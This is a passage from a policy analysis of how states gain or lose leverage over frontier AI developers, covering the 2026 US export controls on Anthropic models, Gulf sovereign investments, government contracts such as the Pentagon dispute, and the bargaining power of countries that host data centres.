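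Critics suspected a political motive. According to the EFF, a digital rights group, Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models to kill people autonomously or spy on Americans, and the government had then designated the company a "supply chain risk". Officials reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. They also reportedly feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but that report rests on a single source, according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US government just set an AI export precedent*. Hostility to Anthropic may have made officials more willing to take a drastic measure, but it can't be the whole explanation, because two weeks later they asked OpenAI to hold back a model too.

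### Is using a model an export?

The letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter, the private notice BIS uses to restrict a single company. BIS had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Commerce also used the second provision to restrict Canadians and Britons, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

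The harder legal problem is what Anthropic was supposed to be exporting. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three possibilities:

- **The weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would affect only foreign employees who can reach them.
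- **The answers.** Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include tools for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking some answers, but an answer about French grammar is not an export of a weapon.
- **Access to the running model.** The letter covered this, and it is the weakest fit with earlier practice.

In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided the customer received no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to do so.

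The Commerce Department could respond that access to a model reveals more than access to ordinary software does. A user can send a model huge numbers of questions and train another model on the replies, a technique called distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of using. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak. Engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules expressly exclude finished programs from their definition of a release to a foreigner inside the United States.

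No court has settled the question. A legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order, but Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the judge little to decide. The uncertainty mostly helps the government, because a company that receives such a letter has to cut off its customers that evening and can argue about the law only afterwards.

The letter also gave other developers no criteria for judging whether their own models might be restricted next. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the evidence, the standard he had applied, and his conditions for restoring access (Rep. Liccardo's office's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026)). Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that no such review was required. The State, Defense and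 Energy Departments, which normally review licence applications, therefore had no formal say in a decision that cut off every American ally.

### The company made the concessions

Anthropic made substantial concessions to restore access to its models. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. It promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, to warn them quickly about serious ways round the safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation, so the order did not produce all of it.

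The government had strong leverage over Anthropic because the company needed the models back far more urgently than Washington did. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to go public, and investors valued it at more than $900 billion. The demands were also easy to meet. A filter and a testing agreement used some computing power and lost the company some goodwill, but neither threatened its business.

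OpenAI made a similar concession without receiving an order. On 26 June it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It said the government had requested this and that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default" (OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026)). An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release, but participation was voluntary. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) questions how voluntary this is now that BIS has imposed controls on Anthropic. Kessler largely confirmed that doubt in July, when he said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's procedure.

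The government can thus influence every American developer with one letter. This is leverage over the companies that sell AI, but it is weak evidence of what foreign states would do for access.

### Denial and coercion

A government can cut off access to a technology to keep others from having it (denial) or to make them do something to get it back (coercion). Denial succeeds as soon as access ends. Coercion also requires a demand that the target can meet, and the target must believe that meeting it will restore access.

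Washington made no demand of any foreign government in the June order, so France could not have recovered Fable 5 by dropping a tax or a Chinese supplier. Foreign users regained access on 1 July, though their governments had conceded nothing. The episode is strong evidence that Washington can cut off foreign users in an evening, but it gives almost no evidence of what Washington could gain by threatening to do so. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, similarly warned against treating the order as a deliberate "kill switch" aimed at Europe (Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*).

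The restriction was also a clumsy way to deny access. Washington took the models away from American companies and hospitals as well as from foreigners, and it treated a French cyber defence agency like a Russian one. A threat to cut off access this way would be hard to believe, because the United States would suffer along with its target.

But Washington could adapt the method. A developer could more easily obey an order against one country than an order against all foreigners, because it can block customers by location and billing address, even if some get round this. An official who can "at any time" add names to the annex of 26 June or remove them could also ask a foreign government for something before adding its cyber agency. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that selectively restoring access in this way makes it a tool of alignment diplomacy. They cite the conditions that the UAE accepted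 for chips, including limits on its cooperation with China. The comparison is plausible, but the UAE wanted something it did not yet have, and a government that loses a service its ministries already use might be more desperate, or might only be angrier.

### The allies' response

The order came three days before G7 leaders began a summit in Evian, France. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models but described their response as "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if Washington switched off access like a light, and said France would put more money into its own AI industry (Newsday (2026), carrying an Associated Press report).

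Macron also discussed ways round the ban with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and led talks on letting "trusted partners" in other countries use the most advanced models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). Washington exempted trusted partners nine days later, but Anthropic described them as American organisations.

Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Fortune (2026) that Macron was trying to play China off against the United States "in order to create some leverage". Macron was signalling that he had an alternative to the United States. Washington lifted the controls within two weeks of the summit, but Lutnick attributed the decision to a new evaluation of the models' risks, and the work with Anthropic is enough to explain the timing. Allied complaints may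 have encouraged officials to settle quickly, but no public evidence shows that they did.

The French government's AI and digital advisers saw the restrictions as a significant step towards making it normal for foreign services to be cut off (French AI and Digital Council, *Dependence Day?*, 2026). They added in their full note that Washington's idea of digital sovereignty, in which the state asserts control over AI companies, now closely resembled Beijing's. However, the European Commission had announced plans to support European AI earlier in June, so Europe was already worried about depending on American companies.

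### The technology agreement with Britain

Washington had attached a demand to AI cooperation six months earlier. In September 2025, during President Donald Trump's state visit, the United States and Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covered AI, quantum computing and civil nuclear power. The non-binding agreement was reportedly worth about $40 billion, most of it private investment.

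In December the United States suspended its technology deal with Britain. American officials were pressing Britain for trade concessions outside the technology partnership, according to Michael West Media's *US suspends technology deal with Britain* (2025), which relayed a Financial Times report. They objected to British rules on food and industrial goods. *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (Fattahi, 2025) adds two more objections: Britain's tax on large digital companies and its Online Safety Act, which regulates harmful online material.

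Unlike the order to Anthropic, this was an attempt at coercion, because Britain knew what Washington wanted and could have agreed to it. The British government replied on 17 December that it was focused on resuming talks promptly (Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025)). That suggests it valued the agreement, but the reply was not a concession on food or tax.

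Washington put pressure on Britain by suspending a non-binding agreement, which cost American companies no sales and, for the same reason, did Britain little immediate harm. The United States kept selling Britain chips and model access. Stopping those sales would have hurt Britain more, but it would also have angered Nvidia and OpenAI. The American demands were broad, covering several laws with strong support in Britain. In the arms trade, suppliers did better when they made a single, limited request, such as asking for Turkey's vote to admit Sweden to NATO.

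### Do buyers leave after a cut-off?

After June, several commentators predicted that the order would drive customers away from American AI. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggested that countries might turn to Chinese products instead. A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank focused on Europe, claimed that European and Asian customers were already looking elsewhere. The size of any shift is unknown. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, Anthropic's other models kept working, and a large organisation takes much longer than that to change suppliers.

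Satellite navigation is a better test because the response took decades. The US military deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate until 2000, and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis after that. European governments approved their own system, Galileo, in 2002, and it began offering services in 2016. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that the possibility of denial alone was enough to make even allies duplicate a service they already received for free.

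The history supports their point about allies, with some qualifications. Europe built Galileo partly because Washington could deny it GPS, but it also wanted contracts for its space industry and a system under civilian control. GLONASS began as a Soviet military project, so fear of losing GPS did not create it. Galileo weakened any later American threat to deny access, but Europeans never stopped using GPS. In 2004 the United States and the European Union agreed to make the two systems work together, and most new phones use both.

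In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, which it classed as a munition. American companies generally sold foreigners versions with 40-bit keys, while customers at home could have 128-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that a French researcher broke one in 1995 in about a week by trying them on a network of computers. Foreign customers could see that they were getting a weaker product. The mathematics was public, so programmers abroad could write strong software themselves, and American companies complained that they were losing business. Washington had largely dismantled the restrictions by 2000.

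Denying access failed in that case because the controlled technology was easy to copy, as open-weight models are. The case is a poor comparison for Fable 5, because a foreign programmer can't write a frontier model from a published formula.

Galileo is the closer comparison for closed models, but Europe had an easier target. A navigation system that was accurate enough in 2016 is still useful today, so Europe could take 14 years to build one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training a leading model has grown two to three and a half times a year. A state that spent several years catching up with Fable 5 would end up with an outdated model. Buyers that fear another restriction like June's may therefore keep using American models for the hardest work and store a weaker model they control as a backup, much as a phone now uses GPS and Galileo together. How good that backup is depends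 on the open models and other suppliers available to them.

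## What influence does a foreign state gain as a customer or shareholder of an AI developer?

A government that can't stop Washington from switching off a model can try to influence the company that makes it. It can buy shares and hope for a say in decisions, or spend so much on the company's services that the company wants to keep it satisfied. State funds from the Gulf and Singapore have bought billions of dollars of shares in AI developers since 2024, while governments have spent far less as customers.

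### Who holds what

Abu Dhabi's MGX has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. It first invested in OpenAI in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion. In February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion round at Anthropic, as EnterpriseAM reports. In November 2026 it joined an $11 billion OpenAI funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to CNA's *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*.

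The Qatar Investment Authority invested in Anthropic in September 2025. It also backed xAI twice, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s XAI Raises $10 Billion at $200 Billion Valuation* (2025) and *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026). Saudi Arabia's Humain says it put $3 billion into the second of those rounds. It also has an agreement with xAI to build more than 500 megawatts of data centres in the kingdom.

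The earliest of these Gulf stakes in Anthropic came from the bankruptcy of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that owned nearly 8 per cent of the company. In March 2024 FTX's administrators sold about two-thirds of that holding, and an investment vehicle linked to Mubadala was the largest buyer. Singapore's state fund GIC has invested more in Anthropic than any Gulf fund is known to have. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* puts GIC's investment at more than $4.5 billion.

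| Developer | State investor | Date | Sum | Share it bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Vehicle linked to Mubadala | March 2024 | About $500 million | About 3% |
| Anthropic | GIC | 2025–26 | Over $4.5 billion | Unknown; several rounds at different prices |
| Anthropic | QIA | September 2025 | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| Anthropic | MGX | February 2026 | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| OpenAI | MGX and other UAE funds | November 2026 | Undisclosed; up to $10 billion under discussion in October | At most 0.8% if they invested $10 billion |
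| xAI | QIA and MGX | January 2026 | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| xAI | Humain | January 2026 | $3 billion | At most 1.3% |

An investor's stake is its investment divided by the company's value after the round. Anthropic's February round valued it at $380 billion, so $1 billion bought 0.26 per cent. A 5 per cent stake would have required $19 billion, almost two-thirds of the money raised. The Mubadala vehicle got about 3 per cent for $500 million only because it bought two years earlier, and its percentage has fallen each time Anthropic has issued new shares.

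Humain calls itself a significant minority shareholder in xAI. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI closes 20 billion dollar funding round* put xAI's valuation at probably more than $230 billion, which would make Humain's share 1.3 per cent or less. Musk's SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026 in a merger that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The merger left Humain with roughly a quarter of one per cent of the combined company.

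Anthropic's listing document, published on 26 October 2026, names no Gulf fund as a shareholder. According to Asianet Newsable, the company individually named investors with less than 5 per cent of its shares only if they were selling in the offering. Only Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, were above that threshold. At the offering price of $83 a share, 5 per cent of Anthropic was worth about $54 billion. A state fund could therefore own tens of billions of dollars of Anthropic without the public knowing, although no reported purchase suggests that one does.

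### What a small stake brings

Shareholders normally influence a company by voting. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust of five people with no financial interest elects most of the board. On most matters, a fund with 5 per cent of the ordinary voting shares would therefore cast at most 2.5 per cent of the votes. A non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX.

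Investors in private companies often negotiate other rights, such as regular accounts, access to the budget, or an observer who attends board meetings without voting. The Gulf funds may have some of these rights, but their contracts are not public. No public record shows any of them with a seat on the board of OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft, by contrast, got a seat on G42's board with its $1.5 billion investment. Any special access to Anthropic's accounts probably mattered more before the company listed in November 2026, because a listed company has to publish its results to everybody at once.

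A shareholder can have influence without votes, as Amazon does at Anthropic. Amazon owns 14.7 per cent of the company in non-voting stock, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. It also rents computing power to Anthropic and resells its models, and its report of a way past Fable 5's safeguards preceded the June order. Anthropic would have to listen to Amazon even if Amazon owned no shares. A Gulf fund has no comparable position unless its government also supplies data centres or chips, or buys the product.

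### How Washington reviews foreign investors

American law gives state funds a reason to accept weak rights. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of government departments, can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. Its reviews can lead the president to block a purchase or order a sale.

In 2018 Congress extended the committee's powers to smaller stakes in companies that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or Americans' sensitive personal data. A stake of any size can be reviewed if the investor gets access to private technical information, a seat or observer on the board, or a part in important decisions about the technology or data. A fund with 0.5 per cent and a board observer can therefore face a review, while one with 3 per cent and no such rights normally doesn't.

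Investors can usually choose whether to notify the committee. They must do so when a foreign government owns at least 49 per cent of the investor and the investor is buying at least 25 per cent of the votes in one of these sensitive companies. The known Gulf stakes are far smaller. A separate rule requires notice in some cases when the company makes technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor. This rule depends on export controls, so the end of the controls on model weights in November 2026 may have narrowed it.

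The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can act against small investors. In 2023 Bloomberg reported that the committee had made Prosperity7, the venture fund of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, sell its stake in Rain, an American AI chip start-up that had also raised money from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Since February 2025 the Trump administration has offered faster reviews to investors from allied countries that keep their distance from China. A fund such as Mubadala, which also invests in China, therefore has to weigh its Chinese holdings against faster reviews of its American deals. The review process gives Washington leverage over the fund and limits what the fund can ask of the developer.

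### The next round of money

A fund that already owns shares can still hold back its next investment. How much that matters depends on how badly the developer will need the money and who else would provide it.

Losing one Gulf investor would hardly affect Anthropic. It had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, after an operating loss of only $693 million in the first half of the year, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. In November it raised at least another $107 billion, $26 billion of it from seven technology companies in a private sale and the rest from its public offering, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). It has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, so it will need far more than it has in the bank, but it can now sell shares to anyone, and its chief executive,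 Dario Amodei, also wants to borrow.

OpenAI was in a weaker position in late 2026, having postponed its listing and set out to raise at least $30 billion privately. Ludlow, Torrence and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with UAE funds, BlackRock for $30 billion funding round*, reported that UAE funds had discussed providing as much as $10 billion. Investors then became more cautious about AI, and OpenAI lowered its target and its valuation. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Raises $11 Billion At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, the round might reach $20 billion.

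If the UAE funds supplied the full $10 billion, they would have provided half the money in that round while owning less than 1 per cent of the company. That would give them more bargaining power than their votes alone. They could ask for a larger data centre in Abu Dhabi, or for OpenAI's support the next time G42 needs something from Washington. There is no public evidence that they have asked for either. OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March, so it probably didn't badly need their money.

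### The Amodei memo

Amodei described this kind of pressure in a message to Anthropic's staff that *WIRED* obtained and reported in July 2025. He told them the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Anthropic had previously been wary of Gulf money and had reportedly ruled out Saudi buyers for FTX's shares in the company on national-security grounds.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favored seeking Gulf investment because he thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without some of it. Rivals were already taking the money, so Anthropic's refusal would not have kept Gulf governments out of AI. He admitted that the investment would probably enrich dictators, and called this "a real downside". But he considered "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" a difficult principle to run a business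 on.

He still opposed large AI training clusters in the Gulf because whoever controls the hardware could use it for military power, whereas a purely financial investor would get only a return. He expected, though, that the hope of further investment would give the funds some soft power and make their other requests harder to refuse. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to those requests, and refusing any that the funds made.

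The distinction between money and hardware is valid in that a shareholder with no votes and no technical access can't run the model. It is harder for the developer to resist pressure from that shareholder. A chief executive who fears that competitors will outspend him may come to see what he gives up for the funding as minor, and he can stay quiet on a subject without anyone outside noticing. Critics also pointed out that Anthropic had lobbied against sending advanced chips to authoritarian states while asking some of them for money.

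In January 2026, four months after QIA invested, Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He was clearly still speaking out about export controls, though Qatar had less reason to object to a remark about China than to one about chips for Doha. By the time Anthropic listed its shares, it needed Gulf money much less than when he wrote the memo. The funds' best chance to ask for something, if they had one, was in 2025 and early 2026, and no concession from that period has become public.

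### Have state investors used their shares for politics?

Economists have studied sovereign wealth funds since the financial crisis, when the funds bought stakes in several Western banks. April Knill, Bong-Soo Lee and Nathan Mauck (2012) found that the funds were more likely to invest in countries with which their own governments had weaker political relations, whereas private foreign investors tend to do the opposite. This is consistent with governments using investment to improve relations, though a fund might also choose such countries because its home economy already has enough exposure to its allies.

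Shai Bernstein, Josh Lerner and Antoinette Schoar (2013) found that sovereign wealth funds invested more at home and tended to buy at higher prices when politicians took part in managing them. So political interference in these funds mostly took the form of supporting domestic companies. Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson (2015) found that companies' share prices rose less after sovereign funds bought stakes than after similar purchases by private investors. This gap was wider when the fund took a seat on the board, or when a fund under strict government control bought a larger stake. The profitability and sales growth of the companies that sovereign funds invested in also declined over the next three years.

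These studies measured returns and patterns of investment, from which it is hard to infer political favours, and none observed a government asking a company for one. But they suggest that the rights attached to shares matter, and the Gulf stakes in AI developers seem to carry few of them.

Barclays is a closer comparison with OpenAI because it needed a state investor's money quickly. In 2008 the British bank raised nearly £12 billion from outside investors, including QIA's investment arm, a company belonging to Qatar's prime minister, and an Abu Dhabi sheikh. The bank wanted to avoid a government rescue, which would have brought limits on pay and dividends. Because Barclays needed the money, the Qataris were able to obtain £322 million in fees through advisory agreements, which the bank did not properly disclose to other shareholders. Britain's financial regulator eventually fined Barclays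 £40 million. Criminal cases against the bank and four of its former executives ended without a conviction.

Qatar had leverage in that case because Barclays had no attractive alternative in the few weeks it had. Qatar used it to get better financial terms, and no evidence has emerged that it asked Barclays for anything political. This is what we would expect from Wagner's argument if a political favour would have harmed the bank more than it benefited Doha.

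Saudi Arabia has threatened to use its assets politically. In 2016 Congress was considering a bill to let families of victims of the September 11 attacks sue the Saudi government in American courts. *The New York Times* reported in April that Saudi officials had warned they might have to sell up to $750 billion of Treasury securities and other American assets before courts could freeze them. President Barack Obama vetoed the bill for other reasons, including the risk of similar lawsuits against Americans abroad. Congress overrode the veto in September, by 97 to 1 in the Senate and 348 to 77 in the House.

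No mass sale followed. Selling quickly would have lowered the price of the Saudis' remaining assets, and they needed dollar reserves to maintain their currency's peg to the dollar. Treasury figures published that May put their holdings of US government bonds at about $117 billion, well below the amount they had reportedly threatened to sell, although they may have held more through other countries. A threat to sell shares in an AI developer would have the same problem, since the fund would take a loss and another investor would get the shares at a discount.

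### Offsets in the arms trade

Customers have a better record of winning concessions from suppliers. Governments that buy expensive weapons often require an "offset", in which the manufacturer agrees to buy parts from local companies, share technology or invest in the country. The manufacturer makes this concession, usually without its own government's involvement. Since 1990 US policy has barred federal agencies from encouraging or entering into offsets, though American companies may agree to them.

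The UAE has run an offset programme since the early 1990s. Its office used the obligations of foreign arms companies to start businesses, including the gas company Dolphin Energy, which became an early holding of Mubadala. Mubadala, which now buys shares in AI developers, grew partly out of this kind of bargaining.

But offsets can disappoint the buyer. When South Africa ordered about 30 billion rand of ships, submarines and aircraft in 1999, its government told the public to expect about 110 billion rand in investment and trade and 65,000 jobs. The benefits fell far short, and allegations of corruption followed the deal for years. The economists Jürgen Brauer and Paul Dunne reviewed many countries' experience and concluded that arms bought with offsets usually cost more than arms bought without them, and seldom bring much new or lasting work. The manufacturer can include the cost of the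 offset in its price, and it can count investments it would have made anyway.

### What governments ask of a chatbot

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offered to help governments build data centres and to supply versions of ChatGPT suited to their languages and public services. In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme, including its sites in the United States. Arms buyers, by contrast, normally expect the seller to invest in their country. The early agreements show that most buyers had little to bargain with. Britain's, from July 2025, is a non-binding memorandum in which both sides agreed to explore projects and OpenAI said it might expand its London office.

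Foreign governments' most common demand is local hosting. A government can apply its own privacy law to conversations stored in its territory, and its police can get a warrant for them. OpenAI now lets business customers in several regions keep their data there, and in September 2025 it announced that it and SAP, Germany's largest software company, would offer German public bodies a service run from data centres in Germany.

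Gulf governments have demanded access to users' messages before, from a foreign company that badly wanted to stay in their markets. In August 2010 the UAE announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's email and messaging in October, because BlackBerry encrypted the messages and sent them abroad, out of reach of the country's security services. Three days before the deadline, the Emirati regulator said the service now complied with its rules, but neither side published the terms. The UAE's leverage was its power to close a market of about half a million users, which it would have had even if the government were not a BlackBerry customer.

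Governments have also asked to inspect software. In 2003 Microsoft began letting some of them, including Russia and China, read Windows source code under supervision, mainly to reassure them that it contained no hidden access for American spies. An inspector would learn much less from reading a model's weights, because nobody can yet predict from them how the model will behave. Auditors have to test the running model. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from American developers before their release, under voluntary agreements that don't depend on Britain buying anything. Its skill at testing has got it more access than most government customers have.

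A developer can make a national version of a chatbot without training a new model. It can add standing instructions that the user never sees, train the existing model further on local texts, or put a filter between the model and the user that blocks particular subjects. The developer can change standing instructions within hours. Further training gives more natural results in a dialect, but it costs more, and the developer has to repeat it for each new model.

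Semafor reported in early 2026 that OpenAI was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE, in the local dialect and possibly with restrictions on content. The ordinary version was to remain available there. OpenAI has described localisation as adapting language, tone and legal compliance while keeping the same facts. But a filter that blocks discussion of the ruling family could be useful to the government even if everything the chatbot says is true.

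Wagner's condition is easy to meet here, since OpenAI gives up almost nothing at first by supplying a filter that the UAE may value highly. The harm to OpenAI would come later. If it gives one government a filter for criticism of its rulers, other governments will ask for the same, and some of them will be larger customers. An outsider can't easily tell whether the UAE got the version as a customer, as a shareholder or as the host of OpenAI's data centres, because it is all three.

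### How large a customer is a government?

Whether a developer fears losing a government's business depends on the size of the contract. For a rough comparison, Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the nine months to 30 September 2026 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). No customer accounted for more than 10 per cent of this, and the five largest together made up about a quarter (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). Those five therefore spent an average of about $1.7 billion each over the nine months, equivalent to $2.2 billion a year.

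Almost no government accounts for a large share of one AI developer's revenue. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic takes in $200 million in less than two days.

A government could become a top customer if it paid for its whole population. In 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, discussed giving every British resident the paid version of ChatGPT. *The Guardian* reported that this could have cost up to £2 billion (about $2.7 billion) a year, which is more than Anthropic's five largest customers pay on average. Kyle reportedly never took the idea very seriously. If Britain had signed, OpenAI would have had good reason to listen to British regulators, but ministers who threatened to cancel the deal would have had to explain to millions of people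 why they might lose a tool they used every day.

Rapid growth in a developer's revenue also weakens a customer's influence. When the Defense Department signed its contract, Anthropic's revenue for the previous half-year was $1.16 billion, so a contract worth up to $100 million a year was about 4 per cent of its annual revenue at that rate. A year later, $100 million was about 0.2 per cent.

### The Pentagon's demand

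The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best-documented attempt by a government customer to change a developer's terms. The customer was Anthropic's home government, which has powers no foreign buyer has.

Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed his department to require that its AI contracts allow any lawful use. Officials argued that the law already limited what the military could do and that a supplier should not add its own rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with what AI could do with data about citizens.

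Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the evening of 27 February to agree. If Anthropic refused, the department would cancel the contract. It might also label the company a supply-chain risk, or compel it to comply under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry. Amodei noted that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

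After Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products and gave the military six months to phase them out. Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. It said the agreement protected similar limits while accepting the department's standard of lawful use.

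Losing a $200 million contract would barely have hurt Anthropic. The designation was more serious because it could make defence contractors stop using Claude for military work, and cautious ones might stop using it altogether. Anthropic's finance chief told a court that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding them probably unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation under another law.

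The Pentagon didn't get Anthropic to change its terms by the deadline, but it got most of what it wanted from a competitor. Anthropic had enough other customers to bear the loss, so in the bargaining model's terms both sides had decent outside options and neither could move the other far. The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to other customers, and might have changed that if the courts had let all of it stand. Three months later Washington had more success with an export licence, which shut off all of Anthropic's sales of two models at once.

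A foreign government can cancel its own contract, but it can't direct American contractors or invoke the Defense Production Act. Its closest equivalent is control over its own market. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. OpenAI restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check, explaining more clearly how it used personal data, and giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training. Italy owned no shares in OpenAI and wasn't an important customer. Its demands were specific and easy to meet, and OpenAI had other European regulators to consider.

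## Does hosting data centres give a foreign government leverage?

Italy could make OpenAI change ChatGPT because it controlled access to its market. A state that hosts AI data centres also controls the land they stand on and can cut off their power. The economist Raymond Vernon argued in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) that foreign investors are weakest once they have built something they can't move. He was thinking of mines and oil wells when he described this "obsolescing bargain", and only part of his argument applies to data centres.

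### How the bargain changes once the money is spent

Before a company invests, it can choose between several countries, so governments compete to offer it good terms. Afterwards it owns wells or buildings that it can't move. The host can then ask for higher taxes or a share of the ownership, and may eventually take the whole business. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) says the host's bargaining position also improves over time, because local firms learn the work and a very profitable project makes the original terms look too generous.

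Suppose a site would earn a company 100 over its life, after running costs, and a similar site in another country would earn 90. Each would cost 70 to build. Before construction, the host can demand at most 10, because the company would build in the other country if asked for more. Suppose that after spending the 70, the company could recover only 20 by selling up and leaving. It would then rather stay even if the host took almost 80 of the 100.

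Kuwait's oil industry followed this course. In 1934 its ruler signed a concession with the Kuwait Oil Company, which belonged to the American firm Gulf Oil and the British company that became BP. The company struck oil in 1938 and began exporting in June 1946, according to Country Studies' *Oil Industry*. By 1975 the government owned 60 per cent of the company, and in March it announced that it would take the rest. It offered to pay "net book value", which is what the owners had spent on equipment, less depreciation, and excludes the value of the oil underground. The Press' *Oil fields taken by Kuwait* (1975) estimated that this would be between $60 million and $80 million. In December Kuwait got the remaining 40 per cent for $50.5 million, according to Time's *Oil*. At about $11 a barrel, the country's oil sold for roughly that much in two days.

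Abu Dhabi was more patient and left foreign companies with 40 per cent of its oil production. The UAE's petroleum minister told Time, "We feel we shouldn't rush things." Foreign companies still own part of Abu Dhabi's oilfields.

The theory has held up less well outside oil and mining. Stephen Kobrin studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries for *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987) and found no inherent tendency for them to lose power to their hosts. Eden and colleagues explain that factories are smaller and easier to move than mines, and that a company can keep its host dependent by continuing to bring in new technology. They cite a study of Mexico's car industry in which the government had most power before the foreign carmakers arrived, because they wanted access to Mexican customers. The carmakers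 gained power once local suppliers relied on them.

A data centre is as hard to move as a refinery, but its most valuable contents are machines that the host can't make and will want to replace within a few years.

### Who controls a data centre

| What the site needs | Who controls it | What happens if they withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | Host government | Construction and expansion stop; existing machines keep running |
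| Electricity and water for cooling | Host government or its utilities | The machines stop once backup supplies run out |
| Physical security | Host government, often with allied help | The site is open to attack or intrusion |
| New chips | Selling company and supplier government | The site keeps running but falls behind |
| Repairs and software updates | Selling companies | Faults and security gaps build up over months |
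| Cloud accounts | Cloud company | Customers lose the service within minutes |
| Export licence | Supplier government | Deliveries stop, and some continued uses may become illegal |

The host government can shut down a data centre but can't run it without the suppliers. Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026), in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, describe a similar problem in the oil industry of the 1970s. New contracts gave producing countries formal ownership, but governments that couldn't examine the companies' operations had little real authority over them. The paper also notes that the comparison fails in places. Oil companies came for something the host already had, whereas AI companies offer to develop a resource for it. A company also has to extract oil where it lies but can build a data centre anywhere with enough power.

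A host government gains leverage over American companies only through chips that those companies own. American companies will own about two-thirds of the chips approved for Qatar.

### What a seized site would be worth

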